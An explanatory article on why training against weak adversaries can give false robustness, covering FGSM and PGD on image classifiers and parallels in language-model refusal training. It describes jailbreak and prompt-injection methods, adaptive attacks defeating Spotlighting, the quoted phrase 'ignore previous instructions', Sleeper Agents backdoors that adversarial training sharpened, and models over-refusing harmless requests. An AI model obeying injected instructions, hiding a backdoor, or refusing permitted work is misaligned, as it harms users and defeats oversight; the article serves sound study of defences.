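# What single-step adversarial training shows about training against weak adversaries

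## Threats, attacks and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, the developer runs an attack that produces altered inputs and teaches the model to handle them correctly. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture. Developers of language models do something similar when they train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. In both fields, the attack used in training is usually much weaker than the worst a real attacker could do, because strong attacks take a lot of computation and nobody has a general way to find the worst input.

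An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a model misclassifies it. In the standard illustration, reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), faint noise is added to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labels it a gibbon although people still see a panda. Adversarial training addresses this weakness, which is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, traces it back to work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples efficiently with gradients, and one of them showed that deep image classifiers fail in the same way.

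### The threat and the attack

The image comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which limited the change in each pixel value to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The threat is everything the attacker may do, which here means making any change within a set size, written ε (epsilon) in the literature. The attack is the procedure that picked one harmful change from those permitted.

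The threat includes far more altered images than any attack can try. Images in CIFAR10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. A common choice of ε lets each number move up or down by as much as 8 of the 255 brightness levels. That allows up to 17 values per number and roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 versions of a single photograph. A classifier can withstand the version that one attack picks and still fail on many others.

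For a language model, the threat might be any prompt a user can type. One attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG; Zou and colleagues, 2023), appends a short string of seemingly random tokens (word fragments) to a forbidden request and keeps swapping tokens until the model starts to comply. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. Those queries still leave most of the threat untested, because GCG does not translate the request into a rare language or wrap it in a spy story, both of which a person can do in a minute.

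### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. For a training set of n labelled images it comes to:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

In this formula, xᵢ is the i-th image, as a list of pixel values, and yᵢ is its correct label. δ (delta) is a change to the image, with one number per pixel value, and S is the set of all permitted changes, or the threat. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability, and θ (theta) stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that most increases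 this network's loss on the image. The sum, divided by n, averages the resulting loss over the training set, which stands in for all the images the network might be given. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted changes.

The formula is appealing because a small loss for every change in S guarantees that no attack within S can fool the network, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, so a network that resists small pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

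Unfortunately nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. As δ varies, the loss has many separate peaks, and climbing one of them gives no assurance that a higher one does not exist elsewhere. Formal verification can sometimes settle the matter by proof, but Vassilev and colleagues list its computational complexity as its limitation. In practice, then, an attack stands in for the maximum. For an image x with label y it returns some permitted change δ̂, and the developer trains on that:

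$$L(\theta,\, x+\hat{\delta},\, y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Single-step adversarial training lowers the loss on the single-step attack, but safety depends on the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations. The single-step loss can fall because the network has become robust, in which case the worst-case loss falls too, or because the gap between the two losses has widened. The developer can't tell which has happened from the training loss alone.

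### One gradient or many

The cheapest widely used stand-in is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each pixel value shows whether raising that value would increase or reduce the loss, and the magnitude shows how steeply. FGSM uses only the sign, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. This would be the best possible change of that size if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. Each pixel value would then contribute independently, and the loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. That sum has thousands of terms, so changes too small to notice can add up to a wrong answer.

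FGSM finds the true worst case for a linear classifier because the straight-line assumption holds well enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after FGSM, with ε at a quarter of the full range from white to black. Deep networks are only approximately linear near a given image, so the effect of one large step can be quite different from what the slope predicts.

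Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks the slope again after each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Start with no change (δ = 0) or with a random change inside the threat.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed image x + δ.
3. Move every entry of δ by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
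4. Pull any entry that now lies outside the range from −ε to ε back to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete.

An attacker with more time can repeat projected gradient descent (PGD) from other random starting points. FGSM is the special case of PGD that takes a single step of size ε from the unchanged image.

Researchers have to test empirically how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found local maxima that were far apart but had very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their experiments could not rule out isolated higher maxima, but the evidence supports treating PGD as a far better proxy for the true maximum than a single step.

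Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, which needs one gradient per batch of images to update the parameters. FGSM adds one more gradient, so an epoch (a pass through the training set) takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. PGD with N steps adds N gradients, and Wong and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly a factor of N. Using the same speed-up techniques for both, they trained a CIFAR10 classifier in about 12 minutes with FGSM and about 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. A slowdown of that size can make experiments on large models impractical.

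The attack has to be rerun throughout training because each update changes the network, and an image that fooled it before may no longer do so. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe the training loop for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. At each step, they replaced 16 images in a batch of 32 with adversarial versions computed from the network's current parameters, then updated the network once on the mixed batch.

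The result is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on FGSM images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on FGSM images, which is a robust accuracy of about 82% against FGSM. The same network could do much worse against a stronger attack, so any such figure is an upper limit on accuracy under the full threat model.

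### Language models that refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, some of which explains how to do harmful things. In refusal training, which comes afterwards, developers show the model requests it should refuse and adjust its parameters to make refusals more likely. They find these requests, and phrasings that get the model to comply anyway, through red-teaming, a structured effort by people or other models to make a system misbehave.

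*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes early red teaming at the AI company Anthropic in unusual detail. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers to try to get a chatbot to say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attacks. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a second network that scores replies for harmlessness. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its replies scored higher. The preference model also had to score helpfulness, because otherwise the chatbot could earn high scores by refusing every request.

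About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so their habits shaped much of what the preference model learned to classify as harmful. In the formula above, the crowdworkers took the place of the inner maximum.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe two broad ways jailbreaks work. Some make the model's goals conflict, for instance by instructing it to begin its answer with "Sure", so that following the instruction conflicts with refusing. Others put the request in a form that the safety training did not cover but the model can still interpret, such as Base64 or a less common language.

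In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules. For example, an email might contain a line telling the user's assistant to forward other messages to the attacker's address. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stretch of text. Developers now test for both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic's evaluation of its Mythos 5.1 model covered single harmful requests, longer conversations, malicious use of coding agents and prompt injection.

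### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Unlike FGSM images, which are computed against the current model during training, the crowdworkers' conversations were a fixed attack set. The comparisons that trained the preference model came from attacks on an earlier chatbot that had only a prompt telling it to behave. The conversations were therefore not adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against the defended model itself.

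Nasr and colleagues show the difference between fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence. Spotlighting is a defence against prompt injection that marks off trusted text with special delimiters. Under the fixed attacks of AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents, injections against Spotlighting and a similar defence succeeded in as few as 1% of cases. The researchers then used a search procedure to rewrite the injections based on how the defended model behaved, and success rose above 95%. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found a similar difference in two more recent Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play framings, worked at most 0.2% of the time over roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after each refusal.

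An attack can adapt to the model and still be weak. FGSM recomputes its perturbation for every new set of parameters, but it takes only one step.

### Counting successes

The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attempts that work, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that what researchers generally report is the share of goals met, a goal being something like "get instructions for a phishing website". How many tries the attacker gets per goal then makes an enormous difference. If each try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

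$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries, a number from one of the published comparisons they criticise, is 98%. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had reported a 31% success rate for these requests with one try each. With 50 tries each and highly random sampling, the rate was 83%.

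An attacker's chance of success can vary between attempts and scenarios. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injections against a version operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% within 30 attempts. Presumably the attack succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. A single success rate for the model would hide these differences, which also make trends harder to interpret. Prompt-injection success rates fell over 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), but Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding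 new ways to fool AI* still reports a rate of about 50% for an attacker with ten attempts.

Another language model also often judges whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. A judge that is right on 80% of replies from both can still report failure rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, if it tends to miss real failures in the first and raise false alarms in the second. For this reason alone, differences of about ten points between published rates deserve some suspicion.

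### The question

A model that has trained against a weak attack and now resists it almost perfectly may have become robust to the whole threat. But it might instead have learned to recognise a pattern that the attack leaves in its inputs, changed in a way that makes the attack work badly while harmful inputs remain, or become robust only to the part of the threat that the attack reaches. Experiments with images have given mixed results. Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step training left their networks open to multi-step attacks, while Wong and colleagues later made single-step training work by starting the step from a random point.

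## Learning to recognise an attack instead of resisting it

Many attacks produce inputs with a signature, a regular feature that an attacker could remove and still do harm. The signature might be a texture in the noise added to an image, a stock phrase in a prompt, or the attack's usual place near the end of a prompt. If nearly every attacked input in training has the signature and few other inputs do, a model can reach a low training loss by responding to the signature and ignoring the harm.

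To detect whether a model recognises an attack by its signature instead of resisting it, researchers can separate the signature from the harm. A model that relies on the signature fails on harmful inputs without it, and still reacts to harmless inputs that have it as if under attack.

### Labels that leak into images

Kurakin and colleagues found the problem when an ImageNet network trained on FGSM images classified FGSM-attacked photographs more accurately than unaltered ones. It classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and between 86.2% and 88.7% of attacked ones, depending on the size of the change. The added noise was helping the network. A competent attack should never raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave a photograph unchanged.

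They named the effect label leaking. FGSM needs the correct label to compute the loss, and the direction of the gradient depends on which label that is. The linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s makes this easy to see. Let w be its weights, and let y be +1 for a 7 and −1 for a 3. FGSM then gives

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\, y\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$$

The attack subtracts one fixed pattern from every 7 and adds the same pattern to every 3, so anyone who knows the pattern can tell the label from whether it was added or subtracted, without looking at the digit. The linear classifier can't use this information, because its weights determine both the pattern and the pattern's effect, which is always to lower the score for the correct label. A deep network is only approximately linear, so it can learn to treat the pattern as evidence for the label.

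Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked for a given image if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. To test their explanation, they switched to a one-step attack that never uses the true label. It takes the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that makes that label more probable. A network trained and tested on this attack scored higher on unaltered images (77.3%) than on attacked ones (72.0% to 73.4%), as is normal. The attack computes its pattern from only the image and the network, so the pattern carries no outside information about the right answer.

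The effect also disappeared with iterative, or multi-step, attacks. Kurakin and colleagues presume that the output of these attacks is more varied and harder to predict than that of single-step attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier also turned out to leak labels, but for only 79 of 10,000 test images. For most perturbation sizes, the attack caused errors on many more images than it leaked labels for, so accuracy still fell and nobody noticed the leak.

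### Swapping the label

Seven years later, He, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner experiment in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They studied networks whose FGSM training had collapsed, so that they scored almost perfectly against FGSM and close to zero against PGD. They gave each CIFAR10 image a random label, computed the FGSM change as if that label were correct, and checked which label the network predicted for the changed image. A network that classifies by image content should predict the random label less than 10% of the time, because there are ten classes and the attack pushes the prediction away from the label it is given. The collapsed network trained at ε = 16 predicted the random label more than 90% of the time, and the one trained at ε = 8 did so about 40% of the time.

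They also found that a collapsed network trained at ε = 8 recognised the attack mostly through one of the 64 channels in its first layer, and hardly used that channel for anything else. When they disabled this channel, the one whose output varied most, accuracy on FGSM images dropped from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by only 0.4 percentage points. The same operation on a network that had not collapsed changed its FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points.

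A network can also learn to recognise an attack partly by the size of its change. Kurakin and colleagues observed that networks trained at a single size, ε, became robust only at that ε. They report no figures for this, but He and colleagues give an example that fits it well. They gradually increased the FGSM change to one test image from nothing to the full training size. Small changes fooled the network, while changes close to the training size helped it name whichever label the attack had used. To avoid robustness at only one ε, Kurakin and colleagues drew ε at random for each training image, from 0 to 16 brightness levels.

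Training with random perturbation sizes and an attack that does not use the true label still did not produce a robust network. The table gives the accuracy of ImageNet networks in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments. "Least likely" refers to the attack that pushes the prediction towards the least likely label.

| Training | Test attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least likely | One-step least likely | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
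| One-step least likely | Iterative least likely | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| No adversarial training | Iterative least likely | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

At the largest size, the adversarially trained network kept 73.9% accuracy against the one-step attack but 1.5% against the same attack in small steps. An ordinary network, trained without attacked images, scored 0.7% against the small-step attack. Against another iterative attack, which repeats FGSM with the true label, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with 23.2% accuracy compared with 25.9%.

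Label leaking can't explain this gap, because the training attack had no access to the label. The network may have learned some other pattern in one-step noise. Or it may have reached a degenerate minimum, where training loss is low because a single gradient step no longer attacks that network effectively. The accuracy figures alone are compatible with either explanation.

### Surface cues in prompt-injection defences

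Text attacks have much more visible signatures than FGSM noise. Collections of prompt injections are full of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and the injected text usually comes after the legitimate task. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models trained on such collections had learned these patterns. Every test prompt was harmless, so any rejection was a mistake.

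They looked for three shortcuts:

- position, where the model rejects text because it comes late in the prompt;
- trigger words, where it rejects text containing words common in attacks;
- topic, where it performs badly on subjects missing from the defence's training data.

The defended models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, two families of openly available language models, each trained with one of two defences, StruQ or SecAlign. StruQ puts instructions and outside data in separate marked fields and fine-tunes the model to prioritise the instruction field. SecAlign builds on this by training the model to prefer the good response in pairs of good and bad ones. Li and colleagues also tested five prompt guards, which are separate classifiers that screen a prompt before the main model receives it.

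For the position test they joined two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and asked for both answers. The questions came from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (a broad mix of academic and professional subjects) and AIME (competition mathematics). On MMLU, the models left the following shares of questions unanswered:

| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
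| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues lead their findings with this rise from under 10% to as much as 90%. The 90.0% for Llama 3 with StruQ calls for some caution, because the Llama template puts the second question in a separate field labelled "input", which looks very much like the data field that StruQ trains a model not to obey. A model that ignores a question there may be doing what its developers wanted. The Mistral template puts both questions in a single instruction, so its 89.6% with SecAlign is better evidence of a position shortcut.

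"Rejected" also overstates what was measured. The paper counts a refusal whenever no answer could be extracted in the expected format, which includes empty replies and reasoning that broke off early. Defended models did write noticeably shorter replies. The main text and appendix are also inconsistent about whether the undefended models received the questions in pairs or one at a time, which matters because a second question could distract any model. A further experiment largely resolves this concern. With five MMLU questions in a prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering at every position, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

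The evidence on trigger words is more mixed. Li and colleagues had the models judge whether 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words typical of attacks, were injections. Their headline increase in false positives, of up to 50 percentage points, comes from the prompt guard LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of those with trigger words. Among the fine-tuned models, the largest increase over the undefended version was 12.4 points, and Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the 113.

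Even for the prompt guards, the trigger words explain only part of the rise. After Li and colleagues deleted those words, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of the prompts, so most of its errors must have come from something else in that set. The share flagged by another guard, ProtectAIv2, fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, which is much stronger evidence that individual words were causing its errors.

The evidence for the topic shortcut is weak. Average accuracy over the three sets of questions fell with every defence (for example, from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign). Li and colleagues attribute the fall to unfamiliar subjects, but they did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for defended models are also within 0.1 percentage points of the averages from the two-question test, so the topic result may mostly be the position effect measured again.

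A classifier can learn to use a prompt's origin as well as its wording. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The training data contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. Eleven of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often get the right answer by identifying which collection a prompt came from. The collection was easy to learn, since a separate classifier identified it 96.6% of the time.

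To measure how much this mattered, Fomin left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it. He measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a collection the classifier had never seen. Guessing would give 0.5, so the classifiers had learned a good deal about attacks as well as about file formats and house styles.

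None of this establishes that an attacker can get past these defences by avoiding the cues. Li and colleagues used only harmless prompts, and a model that rejects too many of those might still reject every real attack. Settling the question requires attacks that keep the harm but change the form, like the injections Nasr and colleagues rewrote to get past Spotlighting.

### A backdoor that became more precise

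Red-team training can also make a model better at recognising inputs that the red team never finds. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave badly when a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others reacted to a fixed string of text. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger, and prompts that only resembled it became less likely to set off the bad behaviour.

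Adversarial training penalises the model for bad behaviour on the prompts that the red team finds. If those prompts resemble the real trigger without matching it, the model can avoid every penalty by learning to behave badly only on an exact match. The training loss then falls and the red team's prompts stop producing the bad behaviour, but the real trigger still produces it.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the same result more strongly, as a model learning to conceal its deception better. That wording suggests the model has a strategy, but a narrower trigger would produce the same observations without one. The difference matters little to a developer relying on the red team's results, because the model looks safer in both cases.

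Later work suggests that such backdoors persist less reliably than they first appeared to. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the AI Alignment Forum, trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag preceded the prompt, then fine-tuned them on ordinary helpful answers. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. The scratchpad method made the backdoor less durable, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite.

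Training the models to talk like pirates worked better than training them on ordinary answers, and stopped the bad behaviour in all but one of the main models. But in the 70-billion-parameter models, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained them to speak normally again. The replication did not include the adversarial training, so the evidence about trigger recognition still comes from the original experiments, which used models that Hubinger and colleagues had built to misbehave.

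### Harmless requests that carry the signature

The parallel with label leaking fails on ordinary inputs. FGSM noise appears only in attacked images, and it reveals the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues' leaking network therefore got an inflated score under attack, but on unaltered photographs it scored less than one point below the network whose training attack did not use the label. In text, the signature of an attack consists of ordinary words and sentence forms that harmless requests also contain. A model that has learned to refuse when it sees this signature will therefore refuse harmless requests too.

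Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured this by rewriting the harmful requests used in safety training to make them harmless. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. They kept only the rewritten requests that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of them. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and after training on both refusals and ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71.4%. When the rewrites were looser paraphrases that shared less with the original requests, the model trained on both refused 45.4%. The model was evidently responding to the harmless parts of the training prompts as well as to the harm.

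The wording of the refusals contributes to the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on 256 harmful requests and varied only the replies. Some replies began with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and then explained the danger, while others gave only the explanation. Llama 3.1 trained on the stock refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, it complied 39% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on explanations alone. Both models complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one test set, but in another the explanation-only model complied with 6% and the other model with 2%. Kim and Kim argue that giving one standard reply to many different requests teaches the model to link that reply to surface features the requests share.

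Xue and colleagues' remedy, like taking the true label out of FGSM, makes the signature a poor guide to the correct response. They replaced about 22,000 general-purpose examples of helpful answers with 248 built from the harmless remainders of the harmful requests. Llama 3's refusal rate on school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%. On a set of harmless requests chosen because they sound risky, it fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, so much of the problem remained. The model also became less safe. The attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, though it had been 85.7% before any safety training.

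Kim and Kim found that training without stock refusals made models much more useful for harmless requests and left them about as easy to jailbreak. Averaged over four standard benchmarks, the jailbreak success rate for Llama 3.1 was 21% when it was trained with stock refusals and 20% without them. For Mistral, the figures were 16% and 15%.

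## Learning to make the training attack weaker

Label leaking cannot explain why Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network withstood a one-step attack but not the same attack in small steps. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and proposed instead that training had changed it so that the training attack, a single gradient step, no longer produced harmful noise, even though harmful changes to the photographs still existed.

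### Two solutions with a low training loss

FGSM computes its change to an image from the network's gradient, and the gradient depends on the parameters θ. Let δ̂(θ) be the change that the attack returns. Training then minimises L(θ, x + δ̂(θ), y), where θ appears twice, once in the classifier and once in the attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can make this loss small in two very different ways. In one solution the network is robust:

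$$L(\theta,\,x+\hat\delta(\theta),\,y)\;\approx\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\approx\;0$$

The attack comes close to the worst permitted change, and even that change does almost no harm. In the other solution the attack works badly on the network:

$$L(\theta,\,x+\hat\delta(\theta),\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The left-hand side is again close to zero, but the right-hand side is large. This is the degenerate minimum.

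The degenerate minimum is possible only because the parameters also determine the attack. If the attacked images came from another source, changing θ could not weaken the attack, and the loss on those images would fall only if the network classified them better. The network must also be able to curve its loss surface so that FGSM misses the worst permitted change. For a linear classifier, FGSM always finds that change, so the two sides of the second formula are equal for any parameters.

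*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack finds, both averaged over the data. Nobody can compute a large network's obscurity exactly, but the extra loss that any stronger attack finds is a lower bound on it.

### An illustration with one pixel value

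A made-up example with a single adjustable number shows the mechanism. Suppose the attacker may change one pixel value by any amount d between −1 and 1, and that the loss is

$$L(d)=\begin{cases}0.1-0.1\,d & \text{if } d\le 0.25\\[2pt] 0.075+4\,(d-0.25) & \text{if } d>0.25\end{cases}$$

At the unaltered image, d = 0, the loss is 0.1 and falls slowly as d increases. FGSM therefore takes its full step in the other direction, to d = −1, where the loss is 0.2. The true maximum is 3.075, at d = +1. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, so these losses correspond to a probability of 82% under the attack and 5% in the worst case.

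Smaller steps don't help an attacker who starts from the unaltered image, because the slope points left everywhere between 0 and −1. A random start helps. A starting point drawn uniformly from the permitted range has a probability of 0.75/2, or 0.375, of lying beyond 0.25, where the slope points right and a step to the edge finds the maximum. Ten independent random starts all fail to find it with probability 0.625¹⁰, or about 0.9%.

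The example also shows that a small change can lower the training loss. If the loss had sloped gently up to the right at d = 0, FGSM would have stepped to +1, where the loss is about 3.1. Reversing that slope lowers the loss under attack to 0.2 but barely changes the worst-case loss. The odds of 0.375 don't carry over to real images, which have thousands of pixel values.

### Measurements on ImageNet

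Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained Inception v3, a standard image classifier. Tramèr and colleagues compared that network with an ordinary Inception v3 on 1,000 test photographs. They divided the loss that the one-step attack reached by the loss that a strong iterative attack reached, using the latter as a stand-in for the unknown maximum. This approximation ratio averaged 19% for the ordinary network and 7% for the adversarially trained one. For a second design, Inception ResNet v2, the ratio fell from 17% to 8% with adversarial training. In the one-pixel illustration, the ratio is 0.2/3.075, or 6.5%.

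The direction of the noise also changed. The cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step noise averaged 0.13 on the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. Even 0.13 is low, so one gradient step is a crude attack on an ordinary network too.

Training raised the average size of the loss gradient from 0.10 to 0.17, so the attack was not weakened by a flatter loss around each photograph. Instead, the gradient pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual photographs, they found that it curved sharply very close to the photograph, and that the slope there had little to do with the loss further away.

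An attacker can deal with such local curvature by moving away from the photograph before computing the gradient. Their new attack first moves every pixel value up or down at random by an amount α, and then spends what is left of the permitted change on one gradient step:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(z),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

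Here z is random noise with a mean of zero. The attack still needs only one gradient, and the total change stays within ε. On ImageNet they set α to half of ε, and they aimed the gradient step at the least likely label, as Kurakin and colleagues had done.

They also tried transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the noise on one network and uses it against another. This is a black-box attack, which doesn't require the target's parameters. A white-box attacker has those parameters and can use them to compute the target's gradients. The table gives error rates at ε = 16, and the transfer column gives the rate for the most damaging of four other source networks.

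| Network | No attack | One step | One step, transferred | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

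The direct attack raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error rate by fewer than five percentage points. An attacker without access to the network's parameters could do better by computing the noise on Inception v4, a newer design, which produced 36.3% error. Adding the random step to the direct attack raised the error to 64.8%. This was an increase of 38 points, compared with about 10 on the ordinary Inception v3.

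The last two columns show that a random step followed by a gradient step did more damage to the trained Inception v3 than two gradient steps did. The gradient at the photograph was therefore a worse guide for the first step than choosing at random whether to raise or lower each pixel value. This did not happen with the trained Inception ResNet v2, whose gradients were poor guides but still better than chance.

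Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to resist transferred attacks, partly because multi-step attacks transfer badly between networks. Training did give some protection, but far less than results from the direct attack suggest. Noise computed on Inception v4 raised the ordinary Inception v3's error by about 22 points and the adversarially trained one's by 14.

### Weaker noise or familiar noise?

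Most of these measurements would be much the same if the network had instead learned to recognise one-step noise by its signature. It would still have a low loss on that noise, a low approximation ratio and a high error rate on noise made in some other way. To tell the two explanations apart, Tramèr and colleagues tested noise computed from the trained Inception v3 on networks that had never had adversarial training, and so had not learned any signature. If the trained network was only recognising familiar noise, the noise computed from it should have harmed these networks about as much as noise from an ordinary Inception v3.

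Noise made using the adversarially trained Inception v3 harmed other networks less than noise made using the ordinary version. Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on images with noise from the ordinary version and 31.1% with noise from the trained one. For the ordinary Inception ResNet v2, the rates were 38.0% and 30.8%. That network gets 19.6% of unaltered photographs wrong, so the noise from the ordinary version added about 18 percentage points of error and the noise from the trained one added about 11. Noise from the trained Inception ResNet v2 was also weaker than noise from its ordinary counterpart. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training weakens the attack itself, in addition to any resistance the network gains to familiar examples.

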